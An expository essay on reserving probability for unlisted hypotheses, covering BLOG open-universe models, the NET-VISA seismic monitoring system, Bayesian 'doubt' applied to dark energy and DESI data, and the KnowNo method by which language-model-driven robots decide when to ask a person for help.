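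The wording also changed what people did. In another case, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache and decided whether to order a brain scan. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% ordered the scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories into specific ones before judging them. This should make τ larger, but not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers asked separate groups of doctors about four possible outcomes of a heart attack, the average probabilities added up to 164%, and each group's average was above the frequency in the medical literature. Also, an expert setting an agent's τ can add appendicitis to the list, but can't break down the part of the catch-all that nobody has thought of.

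## Open-universe models: unknown objects and undetected earthquakes

Seismologists can't list next week's earthquakes in advance, but they know roughly how many to expect and what signals each would send through the ground. They can therefore calculate how probable a set of instrument readings would be if an unlisted earthquake had caused them. Open-universe probability models apply this reasoning to any kind of object whose number is unknown. These models specify what to expect from an unidentified object, so they can be used to answer a version of the question Barnard put to Savage about the penny.

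### Number statements

A conventional probability model starts with a fixed list of objects, such as five dishes or two kitchens. In *BLOG*, Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced a language, also called BLOG (short for Bayesian Logic), for writing models without such a list. The language drops the common assumptions that all the objects are known in advance and that different names refer to different objects (*Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, 2013). Without the second assumption, two blips on a radar screen may come from one aircraft, and the model has to compute the probability that they do.

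A BLOG model describes an imaginary process that builds a possible world step by step. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) uses radar as an example. The process begins with any objects that are guaranteed to exist. A number statement then adds a random number of aircraft, drawn from a prior. At each moment an aircraft may produce a blip, with a probability that depends on its position and speed. Another number statement adds false blips that no aircraft caused. Given the blips on the screen, the model yields a probability that there are aircraft the radar has never picked up.

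Not every set of such statements defines a probability distribution. In another of Milch's examples, a hurricane is about to hit two cities, A and B, in an unknown order, and the city hit second prepares according to the damage in the first. A diagram of the possible influences contains a loop, since damage in either city may affect preparations in the other. But in any one world only one city is hit first, so only one of those influences operates and the process can always finish. If each city's preparations depended on damage in the other, the process could never start. Milch and colleagues show that a BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution if it meets certain conditions against loops, even if the number of objects has no upper limit. Their companion paper, *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (2005), represents such cases with diagrams in which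 each arrow is labeled with the condition under which it applies.

### An urn with an unknown number of balls

Milch's simplest model is an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back. The light is poor, so the noted color is wrong 20% of the time. The prior on the number of balls, N, is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6:

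P(N = n) = 6ⁿ × e⁻⁶ / n!

Suppose that ten draws all look blue. If k of the N balls are blue, a draw looks blue with probability 0.8 × k/N + 0.2 × (1 − k/N), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6k/N. The likelihood of ten blue draws is the tenth power of this, averaged over the possible values of k:

P(ten blue | N) = Σ (N choose k) × (1/2)ᴺ × (0.2 + 0.6k/N)¹⁰

A single ball is blue half the time, and would then look blue ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That makes the likelihood for N = 1 about 5.4%. With more balls the urn is likely to contain some green ones, and ten blue draws become less probable. Bayes' theorem gives these results for a few values of N:

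| Number of balls | Prior | Likelihood of ten blue draws | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 1.0% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 16.1% | 0.6% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The expected number of balls falls from about 6 to 4.5. If the draws had split evenly between blue and green, it would have risen to about 6.3, and the probability that there is only one ball would have dropped to 0.2%.

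The model also gives the probability that two draws produced the same ball, although the balls carry no labels. Before anyone looks at the colors, this probability is about 21%. It rises to 26% if both draws look blue and falls to 14% if one looks blue and the other green. The changes are small because the observed colors are unreliable and two different balls have the same color half the time anyway.

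The number statement supplies a prior for a seventh ball that no one has identified. The rest of the model specifies how that ball would look if someone drew it, so nobody had to invent a stand-in likelihood.

### Finding an earthquake that is on no list

The most ambitious application is NET-VISA, a program that Arora describes in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* as an open-universe probability model. The CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Software at each station picks out sudden rises in the signal, called arrivals. A central program must then decide which arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) report in *NET-VISA* that the stations record many thousands of arrivals a day, and that up to 90% of them are false.

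Under NET-VISA's prior, an average of 4.6 events of magnitude 2 or more occur worldwide each hour. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and events become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The prior for location is a mixture that puts 99.9% of the probability near places where earthquakes have happened before and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the Earth's surface, to allow for explosions and for earthquakes in new places. Far from any recorded earthquake, nearly all the prior probability comes from that 0.1%, so an event there has about a thousandth of the prior probability of one in a place with average activity.

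The detection model covers 14 types of seismic wave. For each type and station, it gives the probability that the station detects the wave, given the event's magnitude, depth and distance. It also predicts when the wave should arrive, from which direction and how strongly, with some allowance for error. A station that detects nothing also provides evidence, because a large nearby event should have registered there.

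Arrivals that no event caused come from a noise process. Each station produces false arrivals at its own average rate, with times and directions spread evenly. The model treats coda arrivals, the echoes that follow a strong arrival, separately.

To decide whether an event occurred, the program compares two explanations of the same data. In one, the event happened and caused certain arrivals. In the other, it did not happen and those arrivals were false or coda. The ratio of their probabilities is the event's score:

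score = P(event) × the product, over all stations and wave types, of

- 1 − d, if the station did not detect the wave
- d × P(arrival | event) / P(arrival | noise), if it did

Here P(event) is the prior density for an event of that time, place, depth and magnitude, and d is the probability that the station detects the wave. The program deletes any event with a score below one. The calculation resembles the one for the catch-all's posterior odds, with the unlisted event in place of the catch-all and noise in place of the explicit list. In this case, though, the detection model provides the likelihood.

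Three arrivals were enough for NET-VISA to detect an event north-east of New Zealand. They multiplied the event's score by about 6,600, 300,000 and 2.7 million. After allowing for the event's low prior and for all the stations that detected nothing, the program still calculated that an event was about 9 million times as probable as noise. Human analysts had also found an event there. The CTBTO's older system had put it about 8 degrees away, in an area where the location prior was some 1,500 times lower. If equally strong evidence had pointed to an area with a prior that low, an event would still have been about 6,000 times as probable as noise. The program can therefore detect an explosion in a new place despite the low prior, provided that several stations record it clearly.

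### Results and current use

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data, using the analysts' final list of 832 events as the standard. The older system missed 30.3% of them, while NET-VISA missed 11.5% without reporting more false events. The gain was larger for weak events. Between magnitudes 2 and 3, the older system missed half and NET-VISA missed 11%.

The CTBTO's own evaluation covered three months and used a stricter list of 7,898 events. NET-VISA missed 1,084 of them, about 45% fewer than the 1,977 missed by the older system. Roughly half the events each program reported matched nothing on the list. Some of these may have been real, since the analysts miss events too. Denser local networks recorded 132 events in the continental United States during the period Arora and colleagues examined. The analysts' list included 3% of them, and NET-VISA found 14%.

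Almost all the events in these results are earthquakes, most of them in places with many earlier ones. The results show that the model is good at finding new events of a familiar kind, but they provide little evidence of how well it would detect a weak explosion in a seismically quiet area.

Analysts have used NET-VISA alongside the older system since January 2018. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found that this added about 4.6% to the number of events on the analysts' full list. The CTBTO is still developing NET-VISA. Shashkin's presentation *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025) covered changes that would let the program use long-term priors. By the end of 2025, 293 of the sensor network's 321 planned stations had been certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025*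 (2026).

### Unknown objects and unknown laws

NET-VISA can assign a probability to an unlisted earthquake because the model specifies how any earthquake behaves. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012), which extends BLOG, requires unknown objects to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model can represent uncertainty about the number of objects and their properties, but it draws all of them from distributions someone has written down.

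The urn model can be wrong in ways that an unknown number of balls doesn't cover. Suppose the draws alternate strictly between blue and green a hundred times, perhaps because the person drawing is secretly switching between two balls. The model assumes that every draw picks a ball at random, so, like Lindley's reasoner with the alternating digits, it still gives blue and green equal chances on the next draw. Adding balls to the urn can't fix this, because the error is in the rule for drawing them. A red draw would be a different problem, because the model allows only blue and green and so gives red a probability of zero however many balls there are.

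Explicit hypotheses can therefore include objects that nobody has identified. The catch-all also has to cover unknown laws, and a number statement provides neither a prior nor a likelihood for those. A designer can cover more laws by writing more general models, and the universal mixtures discussed later are meant to include every computable model.

Some of NET-VISA's assumptions are known to be false. For example, the model treats earthquakes as independent, although a large one sets off many aftershocks. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, aftershocks in the immediate area occurred at five times the model's usual rate for the whole Earth. Still, in a test on about 27 hours of data from the aftershock sequence, 98.4% of the events the program reported matched the reviewed list. This is probably because many stations had recorded the aftershocks clearly, and a false assumption about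 how often events occur does little harm when the evidence for each event is strong.

A false assumption about what causes the arrivals can do more damage, as the coda arrivals show. They make up as much as half of all arrivals, and their direction and strength resemble those of the wave that set them off. Arora and colleagues warn that if the model left them out, it would explain many of them by adding earthquakes that never happened. A nearby imaginary earthquake would fit them much better than the ordinary noise process, which would produce arrivals resembling the one before only by chance. An open-universe model that lacks the right law can therefore compensate by adding extra objects and assigning high probability to their existence.

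For an agent that might ask for help, this makes a rise in the number of unknown objects hard to interpret. There may be more earthquakes than usual, or the model may be attributing something else to earthquakes. The posterior doesn't distinguish these cases, because it covers only the explanations in the model.

### Noise as a substitute for the catch-all

The noise process looks more like a real catch-all, since it collects every arrival that the program has not explained in some other way. NET-VISA also counts seismic events below magnitude 2 as noise, because they are too small to matter for the treaty. But the noise process also predicts the rate and typical strength of false arrivals, which its designers estimated from past data, so the program can score noise against earthquakes as an explanation for an arrival. In line with Cromwell's rule, there is a 10% probability that the process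 draws the logarithm of a false arrival's strength from a uniform distribution, which keeps unusual strengths possible.

This helps the model reject imaginary earthquakes, since without it the model would have to assign a cause to every arrival. But it also makes the model slow to detect that something new is happening. Suppose a station normally records ten false arrivals an hour, and a new kind of machine nearby produces 20 more, spread evenly through the hour. No other station detects them, so they don't look like an earthquake, and they are too far apart to look like coda. The program will classify all 30 as false. The noise process would produce 30 or more arrivals in an hour only about once in four million hours, yet the program can assign this classification a probability of almost 1 because every other explanation in the model is worse.

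The model also has no catch-all whose share could have risen. "This arrival is noise" is a claim about one arrival that assumes the model is correct, so it differs from the claim that the model is wrong. An agent that asked for help whenever it classified an arrival as noise would ask constantly, because most arrivals are noise even when nothing is wrong.

The noise process can still provide a trigger if someone checks it from outside, as Gelman and Shalizi recommend. The count of 30 would fail such a check at once. A designer could also look for false arrivals that come at regular intervals or at several stations together, since under the model either would happen only by chance. The CTBTO has a large team of analysts routinely review the automatic lists instead of relying on such a trigger. This is expensive, but it doesn't require the program to detect its own mistakes.

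NET-VISA uses only the arrivals that the station software has already detected, so a signal too weak to cross that software's threshold never enters the calculation, even as noise. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a successor that models the raw signals instead, so that faint traces at several stations can together count as evidence of an event. This model uses more of the evidence, but the unknown events it allows for are still seismic events of the kind it describes.

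### Models written on demand

A program could write new laws when they are needed, instead of relying on someone to write them in advance. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this with a language model. From a description of a situation, the language model translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge that seems relevant and sets out which quantities depend on which others. It then writes a small probabilistic program, and the system computes the answers using standard Bayesian inference.

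They tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Readers judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how accurately they had shot, and who would win the next match. In the last of three experiments, 20 people made up new details that would change their predictions, and another 20 judged the resulting stories. One detail was that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and the system wrote a program in which the drink multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. A model written in advance could not have used this information, because it would have had no variable for energy drinks.

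The system's judgments were closer to people's than the same language model's were when it answered without a program, and the advantage was greatest in this last experiment. This is evidence that the programs capture something about how people reason. The comparison doesn't show whether the system's judgments were correct, because the athletes were fictional and the standard was human opinion.

The system can help with the catch-all problem in the same way as the colleague who suggests contaminated test strips, by turning a possibility outside the old model into an explicit hypothesis, including a new causal law. In these experiments, though, it did so after the story had mentioned the new factor. It also had trouble when a story required a new kind of concept. It could not handle an injury that affected only later matches until the researchers added an example of ordering events in time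 to its instructions. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker language model than current ones, and Wong and colleagues expected larger or specially trained models to do better.

A stronger language model would still have the problem Sterkenburg and de Heide found with hypotheses fitted to past data, because it would read the match results before writing the program and its priors. If a weak athlete wins unexpectedly, the language model might add an explanation for the win to the program, and the inference would then count the same win as evidence for that explanation. Wong and colleagues did not test for this. A designer could reduce the risk by having the language model write the program before it sees the results, but the program would then omit factors that only the results reveal.

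The system also reserves no probability for the chance that its program is wrong. For each simulated participant, it accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer, and all the probabilities are conditional on that program. An agent could instead generate many programs and ask for help when their answers differ. But Wong and colleagues found that the programs varied too little. In the first two experiments, the programs' answers agreed with one another much more than people's did. If every program leaves out the same factor, they can all give the same wrong answer, and the agent will not ask for help.

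## Bayesian doubt: estimating how well an unknown model would fit

An agent whose programs all leave out the same factor might still notice the omission if it knew how well a good model ought to fit the data. Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, used this idea to give the catch-all a stand-in likelihood, and called the catch-all's posterior probability "doubt". Physicists often know how much their measurements scatter around the truth, so they can calculate how closely a true theory would fit even if nobody has thought of it, though they still can't answer Barnard's question about the probability of heads given "something else".

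### The fit expected of a good model

Suppose there are n measurements, each with normally distributed noise of known standard deviation. The misfit of a model is its chi-squared:

χ² = Σ [(measured value − predicted value) / standard deviation]²

The likelihood is proportional to e^(−χ²/2), and the constant cancels when we compare two models on the same data. If a model is true and has k adjustable parameters, the χ² of its best fit to n measurements averages n − k. With 100 measurements and one parameter, the average is 99.

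Starkman and colleagues set the benchmark at a chosen quantile α instead of at this average. The average would be too strict, because a true model fits worse than that in about half of all data sets. At α = 0.95, the benchmark in this example is 123.2, and a true model's χ² stays below it 95% of the time. Choosing a higher α means assuming a worse fit for the unknown model, which makes doubt harder to raise.

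They also subtract a penalty for adjustable parameters. A marginal likelihood averages over every parameter value that the prior allows, and most of those values fit worse than the best one. Starkman and colleagues assume that the unknown model's prior carries about as much information as a single measurement. The n measurements then narrow each parameter to a range about 1/√n as wide as the prior's, so only about that fraction of the prior fits well. For k parameters the fraction is n^(−k/2), and its logarithm is −(k/2) ln n. Statisticians call this approximation the Bayesian information criterion. With x as the catch-all's stand-in likelihood, as before, the result is

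ln x = −χ²_α / 2 − (k/2) ln n

For 100 measurements, one parameter and α = 0.95, this is −61.6 − 2.3 = −63.9.

The best possible fit would come from a "sure-thing model", which predicts exactly the data observed, as Barnard's rival hypothesis did. Starkman and colleagues reject it as a benchmark partly because no realistic theory predicts the noise in each measurement. There are also too many such models. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own sure-thing model, and before the tosses there is no reason to favor any of them. If a 1% catch-all is divided equally among them, the model that turns out to be right has a prior of about one in 100,000. Its posterior against a fair coin is about 1%, so the perfect fit does not raise the catch-all's overall probability.

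### When doubt grows

As in any calculation with a catch-all, the data multiply its prior odds by x/m, where m is the marginal likelihood of the explicit list. Doubt therefore grows whenever x is greater than m, for any prior share τ strictly between zero and one, but how large it becomes depends on τ. Starkman and colleagues consider prior shares between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ plausible in many cases.

Suppose the only known model is that all 100 measurements have the same true value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. The table gives the results for three possible values of the model's best χ².

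| Best χ² of the known model | x/m | Doubt, starting at 10% | Doubt, starting at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1/114,000 | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 130 | 47 | 84% | 0.05% |
| 150 | 1 million | over 99.99% | 91% |

Nobody has a good way to estimate τ. An agent could do without a value for it by asking for help whenever doubt grew, but it would then ask as readily about a tiny increase as about a large one. An agent that asks only when doubt passes a threshold of 50% needs a value, and at a χ² of 130 its decision depends entirely on which value its designer chose.

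### Tests on simulated data

Starkman and colleagues tested the method on simulated measurements from a straight line through the origin, with a true slope of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of one. They first gave the reasoner the right model, with a prior that allowed any slope from −2 to 2, and generated 1,000 data sets of 100 points each. With α at 0.95, doubt grew in about 14% of the data sets, whether the prior share was 10% or 10⁻⁵.

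The rate is higher than the 5% one might expect because the known model is also penalized for its adjustable slope. Its prior covers a wide range of slopes, almost all of which fit terribly, so its penalty is larger than the stand-in's. It can therefore do worse than the stand-in even when its χ² is below the benchmark.

The remedy is to calibrate α by simulation. The analyst fits the best known model to the real data, generates 10,000 artificial data sets from the fitted model and calculates doubt for each. The analyst then raises α until doubt grows in only 5% or 1% of them. For the straight line with 100 points, this requires an α of about 0.987 for 5% and 0.998 for 1%.

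In the second test, the data still came from the sloping line, but the reasoner knew only the constant-value model. Doubt rose almost to one within five data points in all 1,000 simulations, even with a prior share of 10⁻⁵ and α calibrated to 1% false doubt.

This error was easy to catch. Starkman and colleagues do not give the positions of their measurements, but the 14% rate fits positions running from about 0 to 100. Over that range the true line climbs by ten standard deviations of the noise, and no constant between −2 and 2 comes close to it. Over positions from 0 to 10, the line would climb by only one standard deviation. With 100 points and α calibrated to 5%, doubt would grow in only about 15% of those data sets. An ordinary test for a slope, with the same rate of false alarms, would detect the error in about 83% of them, but someone would have to suspect a slope to run it.

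Starkman and colleagues acknowledge that, as with other triggers, they can calibrate false alarms but not missed errors. They suggest that if the unknown truth is close to a known model, that model may count as an accurate description of the present data. This is reasonable for a physicist summarizing measurements, but less reassuring for an agent about to act in conditions its data do not cover, where two models whose predictions have matched so far may differ. For example, a constant and a gentle slope are hard to tell apart between 0 and 10 but differ greatly at 100.

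### A chi-squared test with a prior attached

The example with a constant value also shows how little of the method is specifically Bayesian. Let c be the value that the χ² of a true model exceeds in 5% of data sets. Once the analyst has calibrated α to 5%, the posterior odds of the catch-all are

[τ / (1 − τ)] × e^((χ² − c) / 2)

provided the best-fitting value lies well inside its prior range. So doubt grows exactly when an ordinary chi-squared test would reject the model at the 5% level. The number of parameters k drops out as well, because any change in the penalty leads to a compensating change in α.

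Starkman and colleagues admit that the approach borrows from non-Bayesian statistics, and that strict Bayesians should have "little interest in the hypothetical outcome of different realizations of reality". They still maintain that a calibrated doubt is more powerful than a traditional test of fit. Their simulations don't establish this, since they involve one known model at a time and a chi-squared test would have caught the same error. The prior is still useful because it turns a bad fit into a probability that one could weigh against the drawbacks of asking for help.

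However, that probability is not coherent, because the stand-in gives every possible set of n measurements the same likelihood, and no probability distribution can do this when the measurements can take any value. The agent in the first section made much the same mistake when it gave one in a thousand to every sequence of 20 coin tosses. Calibration ensures that the agent doesn't always raise the alarm, but it does not make the stand-in a real prediction.

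Suppose the known model is true, the prior share is 10⁻⁵ and the agent asks for help when doubt passes 50%. A coherent stand-in chosen in advance would then cause a false alarm in at most one in 100,000 data sets. Doubt calibrated to grow falsely in 5% of cases causes a false alarm about 0.14% of the time with 100 measurements and about 3.6% of the time with 10,000. Starkman and colleagues argue that doubt about a true model goes to zero as data accumulate, assuming that the model fits about as well as it would in a typical data set. But in 5% of data sets it fits worse than c, however many measurements there are, and the excess grows with more measurements.

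The first version of doubt is best treated as a goodness-of-fit test with a Bayesian scale. It may be a good trigger for adding hypotheses, since a designer can set in advance how often it adds them unnecessarily, but its output should not be read as the probability that the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

### Doubting the cosmological constant

The method was designed for cosmology. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so its density stays the same as space expands. Cosmologists describe other possibilities with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always exactly −1.

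In *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (2010), March, Starkman and colleagues compared the standard model with three known variants. One allowed space to be curved, one allowed w to take another constant value, and one allowed both. They gave the catch-all a prior share of 1% and divided the rest equally among the four known models, so each started at about 25%.

Calibrating α would have required a great deal of computing, so they replaced the stand-in of 2008 with an upper bound. They fitted a very flexible model in which w could take a different value at each of ten points in cosmic history. From the difference between its best χ² and that of the standard model, they calculated the largest possible Bayes factor in its favor:

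Bayes factor ≤ e^((χ² of the standard model − χ² of the flexible model) / 2)

The limit corresponds to putting all of the flexible model's prior on the parameter values that turned out to fit best. March and colleagues concede that this has no Bayesian justification. They deliberately omit the penalty for the ten extra parameters because an undiscovered theory might produce the same history of w with only a few parameters.

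Their data came from 307 exploding stars (supernovae), a survey of galaxies and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. With all three combined, the flexible model improved χ² by only 2.15, which gives a bound of 2.9. The highest bound for any combination was 3.2. The probability of the standard model rose from 25% to 53%, while doubt rose from 1% to 6.3%, although the abstract gives it as less than 6%. March and colleagues concluded that the standard model remained sufficient and that an unknown model of dark energy could improve on it only slightly.

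Doubt grew sixfold, even though the Bayes factor was below three, because the other known models did badly. They lowered the average marginal likelihood of the list to 0.44 times the standard model's, and 2.93 (the bound before rounding) divided by 0.44 is 6.7. To avoid such false alarms, March and colleagues also require the standard model's probability to fall. As a rule of thumb, the prior share multiplied by the bound should be much greater than one, so a share of 1% requires a bound well above 100.

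### A bound that never falls below one

The flexible model includes the standard one as a special case, with w equal to −1 at all ten points, so it never fits worse and the bound is always at least one. The list's average marginal likelihood cannot exceed that of its best model, so doubt cannot shrink while the standard model is the best on the list. An agent that asked for help whenever this version of doubt grew would nearly always be asking for help.

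Extra parameters also improve the fit by following the noise. If the standard model were true and the data were sensitive to all ten values of w, the flexible model would typically improve χ² by about 9, and the bound would be about 100. The actual improvement was so small partly because the data were not sensitive to all ten values. As March and colleagues explain, the observable quantities mostly depend on w through a double integral, which smooths out variations in w.

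A low bound means that no history of w the flexible model can represent would have fitted those data much better. The true value of w could still have changed by an amount too small for the instruments of 2010 to detect. The flexible model keeps the standard account of gravity and of the overall shape of the universe, so this "unknown model" covers only part of the catch-all.

March and colleagues also considered a longer list of known models. If the catch-all keeps its 1% prior while 30 or more models share the rest, an improvement in χ² of 2.3 is enough to make doubt more probable than the standard model. They fix this by setting the catch-all's prior to a fixed fraction of the standard model's, such as a quarter. They then calculate that χ² would have to improve by 5.5 for the two to become equally probable, but their printed formula is too large by a factor of two, and their own bound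 implies 2.8. The improvement they found with supernovae and the microwave background was 2.3, so for a reader with that much prior doubt, the two were closer to equally probable than they suggest.

They make a good case that the bound is not merely a chi-squared test. A chi-squared test measures how well a model fits in absolute terms, which means little for their supernovae because astronomers adjust the assumed scatter until the standard model fits. The bound instead compares a model with an explicit flexible alternative on the same data, scoring the alternative as favorably as possible. It therefore no longer measures absolute fit, as doubt was originally meant to do.

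### The evidence from DESI

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has provided a better check on the standard model. In March 2025 its researchers reported signs that dark energy is weakening. They compared the standard model with one that uses two extra parameters to let w change steadily as the universe expands. March and colleagues knew of this model but left it off their list because they expected the penalty for its extra parameters to make it a weak competitor.

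With DESI and microwave background data, the changing model improves χ² by 12.5, which the DESI researchers report as a significance of 3.1σ. If the standard model were true, an improvement that large would occur about once in 500 times. Adding supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey raises the improvement to 21.0 and the significance to 4.2σ. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025) calculated ordinary Bayes factors for the same comparisons in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* by averaging over the parameters. Nobody appears to have recomputed doubt with the DESI data, but these figures show how it would behave. In the table, the standard model is the only known model, the changing model stands in for the catch-all, and the prior share is 1%.

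| Data | Upper bound | Doubt from the bound | Bayes factor | Doubt from the Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and microwave background | 520 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| The same with supernovae | 36,000 | 99.7% | 28 | 22% |

With the first set of data, March and colleagues' method would raise doubt to about 84%, while an ordinary Bayesian comparison lowers it slightly. A model with ten free values of w would probably raise the bound further. The ordinary comparison also has a weakness, because its Bayes factor depends on the prior ranges of the two parameters. Halving both ranges would multiply the Bayes factor by about four, from 0.57 to 2.3, if the values that fit well stayed inside them.

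Models that let w vary more freely over time, closer to the one March and colleagues used, also give mixed results when they are penalized for their flexibility. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) reports a Bayes factor of about 27 against the standard model when DESI data are combined with one collection of supernovae, and about 4 with another. *Comparison of dynamical dark energy with ΛCDM in light of DESI DR2* (2025) finds the standard model marginally favored by DESI data alone.

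Much of the disagreement concerns the supernovae. Ong and colleagues traced the Bayes factor of 28 to a conflict between DESI and the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae that only the changing model could reconcile. Astronomers have since recalibrated those supernovae, which lowers the Bayes factor to 0.74 and would lower the doubt in the table from 22% to 0.7%. Like the food inspector with her test strips, cosmologists had to consider that the measurements might be wrong, as well as the theory. A catch-all defined by the history of w excludes measurement error, so an agent using it would have raised the alarm about dark energy when at least part of the problem was in the calibration.

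Some evidence against the standard model remains after the recalibration. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy from DESI and the microwave background, and 3.2σ with supernovae added. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the main supernova collections into one of 2,884 supernovae. Together with the other data, this collection gave a 3.3σ preference, but only a weak one by Bayesian comparison. Cosmologists remain divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh as "very convinced" that the universe is not expanding as expected, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong.

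If dark energy turns out to be changing, the 2010 calculation will have failed to detect a false model and instead doubled its probability. March and colleagues warned that new observations could overturn their conclusion.

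## Robots that ask for help when no listed option fits

The catch-alls described so far need a likelihood that somebody sets by convention or estimates. A language model can instead give "none of these" a probability directly, if that is one of its answer options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in KnowNo, a program that plans a robot's next action and decides when to ask a person for help.

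### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct and records the probability the model gives each letter as the next word of its reply. These probabilities, scaled to add up to one, are the options' scores.

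Labeling each option with a single letter makes the options' probabilities comparable, because language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help every time in tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of the time with letters.

The scores themselves may be badly wrong, so KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, as Noorani and colleagues did for their "Everything Else" answer. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and marked the right option in each. If none of the model's four plans is right, the right answer is "an option not listed here". For a success rate of 1 − ε and N scenarios, the threshold is the score that at least

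⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

of the right answers reach, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, that is 341 right answers. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so its right answer reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This figure is an average over all the sets of 400 that one might have collected. To promise 85% with 99% confidence for the set actually in use, KnowNo has to calibrate to about 89%.

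In a new scenario, the program keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. With a threshold of 0.15 and scores of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, it would ask which bowl to use. If the catch-all is among the remaining options and is right, the person supplies the missing action. If no remaining option is right, the person stops the robot. For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score among the right steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

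This trigger differs from a threshold on the catch-all's share, because two plausible bowls are enough to make the robot ask even if the catch-all scores almost nothing. If the catch-all is the only option left, under the published rule the robot would carry it out, but the catch-all specifies no action, so in practice the robot would have to ask.

### Success and help rates

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, with a target of 85%. It asked for help in 18% of trials when the instructions used unusual names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when they were vague about position, and in 79% when they were vague about number. KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives.

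Ren and colleagues then tested real robots. In one task, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and in another, a mobile robot fetched and put away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level. They tuned the simpler rule to produce correct plans at the same rate as KnowNo.

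| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%), KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen (target 85%), KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

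Help clearly improved the plans, and KnowNo needed less of it. But the kitchen robot would have chosen a correct plan without help in 62% of trials and still asked in 67%, so many of its questions were unnecessary. Conformal prediction makes up for a language model's poor scores by having the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which favored the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%.

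Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, reran KnowNo with GPT-4 on household tasks that included safety hazards. It succeeded in 84.5% of cases against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 51% of the cases where the instruction was clear. When it acted without asking, it was overconfident or wrong 35% of the time. The target covers all cases together, so a robot that asks often can meet it while being unreliable when it doesn't ask. For someone deciding whether to leave the robot alone, the 35% figure matters more than the overall success rate.

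Liang and colleagues improved both figures by first showing the model examples of reasoning about similar tasks, which it had written earlier when given the right answers. With the same conformal method, the robot then asked for help in 6% of clear cases and was overconfident or wrong in 22% of the cases where it acted alone. When they instead let the model name the valid options itself, those figures fell to zero and 4%, and success rose to 96.5%, but without the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

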